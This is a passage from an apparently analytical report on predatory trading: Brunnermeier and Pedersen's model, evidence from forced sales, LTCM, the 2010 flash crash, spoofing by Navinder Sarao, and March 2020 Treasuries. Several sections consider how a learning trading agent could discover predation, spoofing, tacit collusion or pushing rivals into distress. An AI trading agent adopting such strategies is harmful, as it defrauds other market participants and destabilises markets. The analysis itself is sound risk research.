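The reason is that a trader's own price impact cancels out over a round trip. Its sales lower the price by exactly as much as its later purchases raise it, so what it gains or loses depends on what everyone else does in between. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that each trader's problem comes down to minimizing

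∫ a(t) X₋(t) dt

Here a(t) is the speed at which the trader buys, which is negative when it sells, and X₋(t) is the number of shares all other large traders hold. The trader should sell while the others hold many shares and buy when they hold few. X₋(t) shrinks while a distressed trader is selling, so a lone predator sells straight away and buys back when the distressed trader has nothing left.

### A worked example

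In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, two large traders each hold 8 shares and have a position limit of 10. Together they can trade 20 shares per unit of time. The supply S is 40, the expected payoff μ is 140, and λ is 1. The starting price is 140 − (40 − 16), or 116.

One of the two traders falls into distress, and each sells 10 shares per unit of time. After 0.8 units of time they have sold all 16 shares and the price is 100. The predator then buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, and the price settles at 110. All three prices match those in the paper. The price would have settled at 110 even if the predator had never sold, so the fall overshoots by 10 points.

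The price rule also determines the predator's gain. The table compares selling alongside the distressed trader with two alternatives. In one, the predator waits for the sale to finish and then buys the 2 shares it has room for. In the other, it sells before the distressed trader starts selling.

| | Predator waits | Predator sells alongside | Predator sells first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 108 | 100 | 100 |
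| Distressed trader receives | 896 | 864 | 832 |
| Predator receives for its 8 shares | 0 | 864 | 896 |
| Predator pays to reach 10 shares | 218 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Predator's net spending | 218 | 186 | 154 |
| Predator's gain over waiting | 0 | 32 | 64 |

By selling alongside the distressed trader, the predator ends up with the same 10 shares for 32 less, because it sells 8 shares at an average of 108 and buys them back at an average of 104. The distressed trader bears the whole cost, receiving 32 less, while long-term investors as a group pay a net 678 in all three cases.

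A predator doubles its gain by selling before the distressed trader does. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that it might be able to do so because the distressed trader delays, hoping for a recovery, or because the predator can trade faster. A program that reacts in fractions of a second can trade faster than any human seller.

If the predator sells n shares alongside the distressed trader, its gain is 8n − n²/2. The first share adds 7.5 and the eighth adds 0.5. The predator sells the eighth share at an average price of 101, even though the price will later settle at 110, because it can buy the share back at an average of 100.50. Hall's flow-analysis trader would make that sale, but a value trader never would.

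### Competition among predators

A lone predator can wait for the distressed trader to finish selling because nobody else is waiting to buy. When there are several predators, each wants to buy back before the others push the price up. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare markets with 3, 9 and 27 large traders, a third of them in distress, while keeping total holdings at 16 shares and total capacity at 20. With three traders, each of the two predators sells only 2 of its 5.33 shares, then starts buying while the distressed trader still has most of its holding left. The price falls to 110 before settling at 113.3, an overshoot of 3.3. With nine traders the overshoot is 0.8, and with 27 it is 0.3.

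Competition among predators doesn't eliminate the harm. Even with an unlimited number of predators, their early sales lower the price before the distressed traders have sold most of their shares. But predation is most severe when there are few predators, unlike herding, which becomes more dangerous as more agents act alike.

Predators could earn more by colluding. If they all waited for the distressed trader to finish selling before they bought, they would act like a single predator, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that they could also trigger more defaults. In the model they cannot collude tacitly, because traders do not see what the others are doing and so cannot punish one that buys early. Learning agents that could infer one another's trades might collude tacitly, as the simulated electricity generators of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did.

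Predation is also unprofitable when rivals have enough spare capital. If they hold far fewer shares than their limits allow, they compete to buy the distressed trader's shares, and the price rises. With three large traders and one in distress, this happens when each holds less than half its limit.

However, Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that traders would not choose to keep that much in reserve. Spare capital earns nothing while markets are calm, so traders will hold it only if crises are profitable enough to make up for this. Suppose there are three traders and a 10% chance that one of them falls into distress. If the others cannot see the size of a distressed trader's position, each trader will hold about 97% of its limit. When one of them does fall into distress, the others have little room to buy, and they prey on it.

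### Pushing a solvent trader into distress

In the example above, the predator deepens the fall but gains nothing from doing so. If its trades had no effect on the price, it would still make 32 by selling 8 shares at an average of 112 and buying them back at 108. By the test in the previous section, this is amplification without an incentive to destabilize, because the profit comes from a fall that the distressed trader would have caused anyway.

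In a second version of the model, a trader's distress depends on the price. The trader must sell everything if its wealth (its shares at the market price plus its other assets) drops to a floor, and rivals can now lower that wealth by selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen define a survival hurdle, the wealth a trader needs to survive if the market expects a given number of traders to fail. If the market expects no failures, the hurdle is the floor. If it expects one, the hurdle is higher because predators will sell in anticipation.

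A trader whose wealth lies between those two levels will stay solvent if nobody preys on it, but will fail if its rivals sell because they expect it to fail.

For example, suppose the price rule from the two-trader market applies, and one trader's lender will force it to sell all 8 of its shares if the price falls to 110. Its rival sells 6 shares at an average of 113, which lowers the price from 116 to 110. The forced sale lowers it to 102. The rival then buys back its 6 shares at an average of 105, as the price rises from 102 to 108, for a profit of 8 per share, or 48 in total.

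If the rival had sold only 5 shares, the price would have stopped at 111 and the lender would not have acted. The rival would have bought its shares back at the prices it sold them for and made no profit, and in a real market it would have lost money on trading costs. The sale is profitable only because it causes the other trader's crisis, so the rival has an incentive to create instability.

Failure can then spread to other traders. The survival hurdle rises with the number of failures traders expect, because more forced sales push the price lower and fewer predators are left to compete. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe a market with six large traders. Three of them, A, B and C, are solvent, but A would fail if traders expected two failures, B if they expected three, and C if they expected four. D, E and F are stronger. All six survive until D suffers a heavy loss on its other assets and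 has to sell.

The outcome depends on what the traders expect. If everyone expects only D to fail, the others prey on it briefly and then buy back. If everyone expects A, B, C and D to fail, A, B and C start selling and fail too. But if E also suffers a large enough loss at the same time, at least two traders must fail. That brings down A, which brings down B, which brings down C, so the wider crisis becomes the only possible outcome. The crisis can also spread between markets, because a trader in trouble sells whatever it owns, and predators follow it from one asset to the next.

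According to a history that Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite, deliberate attacks of this kind were not uncommon in the United States before 1933. In a bear raid, a ring of traders picked a stock that others had bought with borrowed money and sold it short until the lenders made margin calls.

A lender can force a sale more directly. When the hedge fund Granite Partners got into difficulty in 1994, its main brokers gave it less than 24 hours to meet a margin call. Two of them, Merrill Lynch and DLJ, then allegedly sold its collateral below market prices in an auction open to only a few other brokers. When an asset rarely trades, a broker has some freedom to decide what it is worth, and a low valuation can create the shortfall that entitles the broker to sell.

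The theory therefore supports the stronger of Hall's two warnings, but only for a market where someone is already close to a limit. It also assumes that every large trader knows who is vulnerable and how events will unfold. Brunnermeier and Pedersen acknowledge that in a noisier market, a would-be predator may become prey.

### When rivals hold back or buy

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the predator gains exactly what the distressed trader loses, so large traders as a group have nothing to gain from restraint. *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007) added the effect of trading speed, making the price depend both on how many shares the large traders hold and on how fast they are trading at that moment. When a predator races a distressed trader to sell, their speed pushes the price down and both receive less. The predator gains only between half and four-fifths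 of what the distressed trader loses.

This waste gives large traders who meet repeatedly a reason to spare one another, since any of them may be the forced seller next time. Their restraint lasts only if each cares enough about the future to pass up a profit today, and if all are about equally likely to become forced sellers. In one of the paper's examples, with two traders, cooperation is impossible if either has more than 64% of the business.

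Restraint also depends on the size of the forced sale. When sizes vary in the model, rivals hold back below a certain threshold and prey above it, and nobody punishes them later for doing so. If sizes follow a normal distribution and cooperation is only just sustainable, the threshold is 1.37 standard deviations, so rivals prey on about one forced sale in six. Carlin and colleagues offer this as a reason why markets are usually liquid but can suddenly become illiquid. They cite Pástor and Stambaugh, who counted only 14 months of very low liquidity between 1962 and 1999. If they are right, traders are least likely to show restraint when a forced sale is large enough to threaten the market.

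Carlin and colleagues give a real-world example from August 2004, when Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes. According to rival traders, it bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. The trades were legal, but other dealers said the bank had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. The newspaper account that Carlin and colleagues quote mentions no forced seller, so the episode is better evidence of a breakdown in cooperation than of predation.

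A shorter horizon would make predation more attractive here, although it made starting a crisis less attractive in the previous section's example. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to spare a rival who might later spare it in return. This applies only where the same few traders deal with one another repeatedly, as in some bond markets, because an agent on an anonymous exchange would not know which rivals to spare.

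Competitors may also help the seller. *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (Schöneborn and Schied, 2007) studies a seller who must finish quickly while competitors who know her plans can trade for longer. Whether they prey on her or buy from her depends on how the market responds to trades, how many competitors there are and how long they have. If her orders depress the price only while she is trading, a patient competitor can buy from her cheaply and sell after the price recovers. If the price stays down, competitors do better by selling when she does and buying back later. The seller should therefore keep her plans secret if she expects predators, but announce them if she expects buyers.

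### Evidence from large sales

Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *Brokers and order flow leakage*, tested whether investors prey on forced sellers, using trading records that identify the fund manager and broker behind each trade. They found about 400 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which a manager sold unusually heavily for at least five trading days in a row. The average case involved about 20 stocks. Prices fell and then recovered, which suggests that the managers were selling because they needed cash, not because of bad news.

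The selling managers used 29 brokers on average, and many of these brokers handled too little of the trading to notice the sale. Barbon and colleagues therefore focused on brokers that handled a large share of it. These brokers' other clients were more likely to sell the same stocks than to buy them. The brokers' best clients, measured by trading volume and commissions, were more than twice as likely to prey on the seller as their small clients.

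These clients earned about 0.25% over ten days from predation. The selling fund's trading costs were about 40% higher when it used a broker that probably knew about the sale. The best clients who joined in also paid higher commissions than before, so the brokers seem to have profited as well.

The pattern remained when the researchers left out recessions, earnings announcements and other negative news, which suggests that these clients weren't just reacting to the same bad news as the seller. The researchers also looked at 27 fund families that lost investors after a trading scandal in 2003. These funds had to sell for reasons unrelated to the stocks they held, and clients of their brokers again sold the same stocks on the same days.

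Nobody observed a broker passing on information, so the leak is inferred from who traded and when. Within ten days of the end of the forced sale, other managers had bought back between 30% and 42% of the positions they had sold, which fits the theory, but they had not bought back the rest. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A 2017 draft put the profit at 50 basis points or more and found that the seller's costs almost doubled.

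Index funds provide another test, because they have to buy a stock when it joins their index. Since 1989, Standard & Poor's has announced changes to the S&P 500 a week ahead. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite research by Lynch and Mendenhall (1997), who found that a stock's price jumps on the announcement, keeps rising until the stock joins, and then partly falls back. The model predicts this pattern if other traders buy first and then sell to the index funds, although the funds' own buying could explain part of the reversal.

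However, announcing a trade doesn't necessarily attract predators. Suppose an oil fund replaces its expiring futures contracts every month on dates it publishes in advance. Other traders could prey on the fund or compete to take the other side of its trades. Under Schöneborn and Schied's model, announcing the dates could lower the fund's costs if the market recovers quickly from large orders.

In a study by van Kervel and Menkveld (2018), cited by Barbon and colleagues, high-frequency traders took the other side of short-lived institutional orders but traded in the same direction as long-running ones.

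### Long-Term Capital Management

The best-known alleged case of predatory trading is the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. *Business Week* wrote in 2001 that Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with LTCM had sold the assets LTCM needed to sell, driving their prices down faster. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information.

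One of LTCM's partners compared the fund's position to that of an insurer. Selling more hurricane insurance does not make a hurricane more likely, he said, but in financial markets the people who know that you have sold insurance against a disaster "can make it happen".

The best evidence comes from the market for Treasury bond futures, where LTCM held short positions. A trader forced to close a short position must buy, so a predator would buy first and sell to that trader at a higher price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that Fang Cai (2002) found floor traders in Chicago exploiting their knowledge of LTCM's positions.

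Cai's finding supports the claim that traders profited from LTCM's distress, but it covers one market and does not show that they caused it. A bank with similar positions would also have had its own reasons to sell as prices fell. Its trades would have looked the same whether it was protecting itself or preying on LTCM.

US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress in October 1998 that a forced sale of LTCM's portfolio could have caused large losses at firms with no direct connection to the fund. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe this kind of contagion, but a chain of margin calls could produce it without any predator.

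### What a learning agent would need to observe

A predator in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model needs to know only whether it is in distress itself, how many other traders are in distress, and how much time has passed. It does not need to watch the price. In the model it learns of the distress automatically, but a real agent would have to work out that a large sale was under way, that the seller could not stop, and roughly how much the seller had left to sell.

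Some firms already have this information. A hedge fund's prime broker, the bank that lends to it and handles its trades, sees what the fund does each day and may know when it is about to breach a risk limit. Schöneborn (2008), in *Trade execution in illiquid markets*, points out that an investor with a large order often asks several banks for a price. The banks that don't win the business still know about the order. A bank's trading agent that could use such records would have a large advantage over one that sees only public prices.

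Forced sales can also be predictable because the sellers follow known rules. In the 1987 stock market crash, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fall. The Brady Report, the official inquiry into the crash, found that the prospect of these sales encouraged aggressive traders to sell first. An agent could learn such a rule from past prices without being told about it.

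Ordinary trading is also partly predictable, because fund managers tend to spread a large order over several days. Barbon and colleagues found a correlation of about 35% between successive large trades, so a heavy sale today makes another more likely tomorrow. An agent that sees only anonymous orders might learn to recognize a persistent seller, but would have more difficulty telling whether the seller was in trouble or acting on bad news. If the news is bad, the price will not recover, and buying back would bring no special profit.

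Forced sales are much more common than market crises, which makes predation easier to learn than the strategy in the previous section. Barbon and colleagues found about 25 forced sales a year in data that cover only some institutions. The agent can also learn the strategy gradually, because even a small trade can be profitable. In the two-trader example, a predator that sells a single share makes 7.5.

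But the reward is delayed. Halfway through the sale in that example, the predator's cash and remaining shares are worth 880, compared with 896 if it had sold nothing. By the end of the sale both amounts are 864, and the predator gains 32 only as it buys back. An agent rewarded at each step for the change in the value of its holdings would need a horizon long enough to include the recovery, which would be days or weeks for the sales that Barbon and colleagues studied.

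The profit is also small compared with ordinary price movements. If a stock's ten-day returns have a standard deviation of 6%, it takes about 4,500 independent trades to distinguish an average gain of 0.25% from zero, at the same standard of evidence as before. The 400 sales, of about 20 stocks each, provide roughly 8,000 trades, but trades in stocks that one fund sells in the same week are not independent. A large broker might collect enough examples, but a single hedge fund probably could not.

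Learning to push a solvent trader into distress is harder still. Small experiments earn nothing, because the agent profits only if the price reaches the level at which the other trader has to sell. The agent would need to know that level or reach it by chance, and outside public blockchains, traders and their lenders keep it private. But in a simulated market, the designers set the margin rules, and an agent that trains against the same borrowers thousands of times could find their limits by trial and error.

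## The 2010 flash crash: did fast traders cause it, deepen it or profit from it?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain either move. The flash crash is a useful test of the theory because some trading programs made money from the turmoil, and regulators could identify the account behind each trade in the market where it began.

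Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash for nearly five months. In their final findings, released on 30 September 2010 and listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they traced it to one very large sale of a contract called the E-mini.

### Thirty-six minutes

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which was roughly $55,000 at the time of the crash. It trades only on one electronic market, run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where traders cannot see one another's names.

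Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's ability to pay its debts. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *The New York Times* identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

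A rule like this can increase its own rate of selling. In a 2014 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues counted about 62,000 contracts traded in the same 13 minutes on an average day earlier that week. At that pace, the program would have sold about 400 contracts a minute and taken three hours. During the crash, volume was eight times as high, so the rule called for about 3,300 a minute. Part of that volume came from traders reselling contracts they had bought from the company. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

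The first buyers of the E-mini futures included high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders were also selling, and the E-mini lost about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts to one another, which CFTC and SEC staff called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning, while the mutual fund company still had about 40,000 to sell.

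The price was 1,127.75 when the sale began. By 2:45:27 it had fallen to 1,070, and about a second later it was 1,056, as Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) describe in *The Flash Crash*, an earlier draft of the same paper. The next trade would have lowered it by another 6.5 points. The exchange's system halts trading when a single trade would move the price by more than 6 points, so it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, the price began to climb within seconds, and by 3:06 it had recovered to 1,123.75.

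Many individual shares fell further and recovered later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level.

### What the trading records show

In the published version of *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential exchange records that identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern.

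An intermediary was an account that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of the contracts it traded that day, and its position each minute had to stay close to its end-of-day position. Kirilenko and colleagues called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They based these labels on the three days before the crash, so an account that changed its behaviour on 6 May stayed in its group.

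Fundamental buyers and sellers, such as pension funds and the mutual fund company, were accounts whose purchases and sales over the day differed by at least 15% of their trading volume. Small traders traded fewer than 10 contracts in a day. The rest were opportunistic traders, a mixed group that probably included the arbitrageurs. The 2014 draft contains the totals for each group.

| Group | Accounts | Net purchases in the fall | Net purchases in the recovery |
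|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 1,368 | −2,477 |
| Market makers | 179 | 1,205 | −1,566 |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 49,665 | 110,369 |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 31,446 | 3,909 |
| Small traders | 6,880 | −85 | −58 |

The predators Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe sell during the fall and buy during the recovery. The high-frequency traders as a group did the opposite. During the fall, they sold more than 150,000 contracts and bought slightly more than they sold. However, these are totals for 16 accounts, and one or two of those accounts could still have behaved like predators.

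The total also combines early buying with later selling. The high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, then sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause. They sold aggressively, accepting buyers' standing offers instead of waiting for new buyers to come to them. They were now competing with the mutual fund company for the few buyers left, and the price fell faster. Fundamental sellers sold far more, a net 83,599 contracts, but the high-frequency traders sold when very few offers to buy remained.

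Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash. The E-mini's price moves in ticks of 0.25 points, worth $12.50 a contract. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by a tick than when it did not move, while market makers sold about 14 more. During the crash the market makers' pattern changed, but the researchers found no significant change in the high-frequency traders' pattern.

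This result has two limits. First, the fall lasted only 13 minutes, so the estimate is imprecise. Given its margin of error, the high-frequency traders' response to a one-tick move could have changed by 40% in either direction without the test detecting it. Second, a program can deepen a crash without changing its behaviour. Selling when the price drops does little harm in a calm market, where the price often rises next, but it deepens a sustained fall.

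The researchers' conclusion became more cautious over time. In 2010 they wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. In 2014 they still wrote that these traders had contributed to it. In 2017 they reported that the traders' pattern did not change, and they declined to draw causal conclusions from the test because prices and holdings affect each other. All three versions use the same four days of records, so the researchers had no new evidence that high-frequency traders did not deepen the fall.

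The study does not independently confirm the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and CFTC and SEC staff relied partly on their early analysis. The CFTC later cut off academic access to the data, and the researchers doubted that anyone else could ever check their results.

### How the high-frequency traders made money

Suppose buyers are offering to buy only 100 more contracts at 1,000.00, and more sellers are on the way. High-frequency traders sell 100 contracts to those buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, slower traders sell to them at that price, and the high-frequency traders make 100 × 0.25 × $50, or $1,250. If the selling stops, they can often buy the contracts back at 1,000.00 and lose only the fees. Kirilenko and colleagues offered this example to explain why, over the three days before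 the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of all aggressive selling but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop.

On 6 May these shares fell to 26% and 39%, but there were far more opportunities. The researchers counted 4,377 such price drops, about three times the daily average earlier in the week. In the December 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated each group's profit by multiplying its holdings by each price change. The high-frequency traders made money on all four days and appeared to do even better on 6 May, while the slower market makers suffered significant losses. The estimate assumes that everyone started the day with no position and covers only the E-mini, so it leaves out whatever these firms gained or lost on stocks.

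High-frequency traders therefore seem to have profited from the instability, but that doesn't mean they had an incentive to produce it. In the example, the $1,250 depends on other people continuing to sell, because the high-frequency traders make nothing from pushing the price down one tick by themselves. They earn the money by predicting a fall slightly sooner than others, and their sales bring it forward by a few thousandths of a second. Thousands of such trades in the same direction can amplify a crash by speeding it up.

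The high-frequency traders' holdings support the same reading. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and they were net buyers over the 13 minutes of the fall. Someone who expected to gain from a deeper crash would have taken a large short position first.

### The dispute over the large seller

The official account gives the mutual fund company's program a central role, though not the only one. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote the day after the account's release that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, *Crash Cart*, 2010). He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, high volume and a shortage of buyers before the sale began.

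The market data firm Nanex argued that the program had not driven the price down, because it only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to take them. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied this seller's trades and found, as Kirilenko and colleagues report, that half its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price buyers are offering. The program therefore probably did push prices down directly. Waiting for buyers would also have done some harm, because it would have used up buyers who might have bought from someone else.

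Judging by its size, the program was important but probably could not have caused the crash by itself. It sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell, roughly 7% of all trading and 37% of what fundamental sellers sold, so other investors accounted for most of the selling pressure. There had been two sales at least as large in the previous 12 months, one of them by the same company, and neither is remembered for causing a crash.

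The recovery began at 2:45, when buyers became more willing to buy, though selling did not ease. According to Posner, the whole sale took about 20 minutes, so the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in the seven minutes or so after the pause, while the price was rising. Fundamental sellers sold more on balance in the recovery than in the fall, but fundamental buyers more than doubled their purchases.

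It isn't clear why buyers had stayed away. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that some could not tell whether the price was falling because of bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers. Others may have bought earlier in the day and been unable to take on more. The five-second pause gave them time to decide and interrupted the trading among the high-frequency traders. Such pauses, often called circuit breakers, are now a common safeguard.

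### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao ran a program for more than two hours on 6 May 2010 that placed large sell orders slightly above the market price. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, so hardly anyone could trade with them. They were worth about $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. Other traders would see the orders, expect heavy selling and lower their prices. The CFTC put his profit that day at about $879,000.

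Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement.

The plea establishes that he deceived other traders for profit, but not that he caused the flash crash, because neither offence requires proof of that. The authorities had alleged only that he contributed to an imbalance of orders, one of the conditions behind the crash, and no court weighed the evidence for this claim because there was no trial. The spoofing count had to concern trading after the crash, because the specific US ban on spoofing took effect in 2011.

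The timing doesn't show whether Sarao's orders contributed to the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. By then his orders could have made buyers more cautious and the market thinner, but he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used don't show this either, because they cover only completed trades and Sarao cancelled his misleading orders.

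### Three explanations and the five conditions

The mutual fund company's program was a badly written rule that did not gain from the crash. Each point the index lost cost the company $1.75 million on the 35,000 contracts the program sold during the fall, so the program does not meet the first of the five conditions. It meets the second, because it could deepen a crisis, but the company would have been better off if it had not. Adding a minimum price or a maximum speed to the rule would have fixed the problem and served the company's own interests.

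The market makers and other buyers who withdrew were protecting themselves. No rule obliged anyone to keep offering to buy E-minis, and about half of the market makers closed their positions and left once the recovery began. Those who had bought as prices fell lost money. By the test in the second section, these traders also amplified the crash without having an incentive to destabilize the market. Better-designed programs would not necessarily prevent this, because withdrawing is often sensible for each individual trader.

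Only the high-frequency traders and Sarao might fit the third explanation, a gain from instability. The high-frequency traders meet the first condition if the profit estimate is right, and they meet the second at least for deepening a crash that has already begun. The evidence doesn't show that they meet the third, which requires the gain from making the crash worse to exceed the cost. They had no large position that would pay if the market collapsed, and nobody has shown that they earned more from their 2,000-contract sale than they would have if the price had held steady. The simplest explanation for that sale is that they wanted to get rid of contracts that were losing value.

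Sarao is a closer match for an agent that learns to profit from instability. According to the CFTC, he profited from price moves that his own orders produced, so he had an incentive to cause them, and for years nobody stopped him. But the moves were small, he could repeat them day after day, and he didn't need a crash to profit.

The flash crash provides the least evidence about the fourth condition, that training can lead an agent to discover the strategy, because the trading records show what the programs did that day but not how they came to do it. People largely designed these programs. The mutual fund company's rule was a fixed percentage, and Sarao had a programmer build his tool to do what he wanted. The high-frequency firms' methods are secret, and some may have used statistical learning to predict prices. Firms also keep the programs that make money and drop those that don't, which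 over time could favour behaviour that does well in turbulent markets even if nobody intends it.

The records give some idea of what an agent could easily learn. The E-mini's price dropped more than 4,000 times on 6 May, and each drop benefited whoever had sold just before it. An agent trained on trading profit could learn the high-frequency traders' technique from a few days of data. It would then add to the next crash without any interest in causing one. Learning to start a crash would be much harder, since the four days of records include only one. Spoofing, by contrast, can be profitable within seconds in an ordinary market, so an agent might discover it without ever seeing a crash. Researchers have explored this possibility in simulations.

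## The March 2020 Treasury market: instability from constraints or from profit seeking?

The flash crash lasted about half an hour and ended without a rescue. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the market for US government bonds (Treasuries) malfunctioned for about two weeks. It recovered only when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought bonds on an unprecedented scale. Most of the traders who made the fall in prices worse seem to have been short of cash or protecting themselves. But the episode also suggests that a learning agent could fairly easily discover how to profit from instability by offering less liquidity when other firms cannot replace it.

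### A safe asset that fell in a panic

A Treasury pays fixed sums on fixed dates, so when its price falls, its yield (the annual return to someone who buys it now) rises. In a panic, investors usually sell shares and buy Treasuries because few of them expect the US government to default. This buying pushes yields down. The pattern held until early March 2020, when the 10-year yield reached a record low.

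The pattern then reversed between 9 and 18 March, when the 10-year yield rose by 0.64 percentage points while shares kept falling (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021, *The Treasury market in spring 2020*). A rise of that size lowers the price of a 10-year bond by about 6%. Vissing-Jorgensen concluded that mutual funds, foreign official institutions and hedge funds urgently needed cash, and ruled out fear of default or inflation as the main cause.

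Trading also became much more expensive. *Still the World's Safe Haven?* (Duffie, 2020) reports that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened tenfold and the amount on offer in the order book fell to a tenth of its earlier level. *What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading* (Dobrev and Meldrum, 2020) examines the largest electronic market for Treasuries millisecond by millisecond. On 21 February, a typical day, the gap for the 10-year bond moved between two values one tick apart, where a tick is about 1.6 cents per $100 of bonds. On 13 March it swung between one tick and more than ten.

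The Federal Reserve announced a large buying programme on 15 March, but yields fell only after it increased its purchases on 19 March. Vissing-Jorgensen argues that the purchases themselves ended the spike, because the announcement did not help holders who needed cash immediately. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in the first quarter, and Price, a Reuters journalist, puts the whole intervention at $1.6 trillion.

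### The basis trade

Suspicion soon fell on hedge funds that had borrowed heavily for the basis trade. This trade exploits a small gap between a Treasury's current price and its price in a futures contract, an agreement to deliver the bond later.

Suppose a fund buys Treasuries for $100 million and sells futures that commit it to deliver them in three months for $100.5 million. It borrows $98 million of the purchase price in the repo market, where lenders provide cash, often overnight, and hold bonds as security. Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, give the profit as

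F − P(1 + r)^T

where F is the futures price, P the price of the bond, r the annual repo rate and T the time to delivery in years. At a repo rate of 1.6%, the fund makes about $100,000. That is only 0.1% of the bonds' value, but it is 5% of the $2 million that the fund put in, earned in three months.

The two prices must meet on the delivery date, so the profit is almost certain for a fund that can keep both positions until then. In the meantime, the fund must pay any loss on the futures in cash. Suppose the bonds rise by $1 million and the futures by $2 million. The fund owes $2 million on the futures and can raise only about $1 million by borrowing more against its bonds, so it must find another $1 million, half of its original stake. The exchange may also demand a larger deposit because prices have become volatile, and the repo lender may charge more the next morning or refuse to renew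 the loan.

A fund that runs out of cash has to sell its bonds and buy back its futures. The sale pushes bond prices down and the purchase pushes futures prices up, which widens the gap between them and causes losses for every other fund with the same trade.

Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko (2020), in *Leverage and margin spirals in fixed income markets during the Covid-19 crisis*, argued within weeks that a spiral of forced sales had occurred. The conditions for one were present. Barth and Kahn (2021), in *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect*, estimate that the basis trade peaked at $400–500 billion and accounted for more than a quarter of dealers' repo lending. Between 28 February and 16 March, the exchange raised the deposits it required on futures for medium-term Treasuries by more than 30% and more than doubled them for long-term bonds. Futures prices rose faster than bond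 prices, and the repo rates that hedge funds paid peaked around 17 March.

### Who sold, and whose sales mattered

Barth and Kahn estimate that hedge funds sold roughly $100 billion of Treasuries as they shrank their basis trades. The funds' short positions in the main futures contracts fell from $659 billion to $554 billion between 18 February and 17 March. But Barth and Kahn conclude that these sales were probably a consequence of the turmoil rather than its main cause.

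Barth and Kahn's evidence comes from the bonds that basis traders hold. A futures seller can choose which of several similar Treasuries to deliver, and the funds concentrate on the cheapest one. In March 2020 this bond became more expensive relative to similar Treasuries, and its premium peaked between 11 and 17 March, when the market was at its worst. If the funds' sales had caused the disruption, the bond should have become relatively cheaper. Barth and Kahn acknowledge a gap in this argument, since funds might have sold other Treasuries to raise cash and keep their basis trades open.

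Foreign holders sold more. Barth and Kahn report that foreign holdings fell by $257 billion in March, including $147 billion held by central banks and other official institutions, which probably wanted dollars to support their currencies. Exante Data's *2020 UST March Madness* quotes an official review that puts net foreign sales at almost $300 billion but attributes only about a fifth to official institutions. Part of the discrepancy may come from hedge funds registered abroad, which some of the statistics count as foreign holders and others probably leave out. Sales by foreign holders and sales by hedge funds therefore partly overlap.

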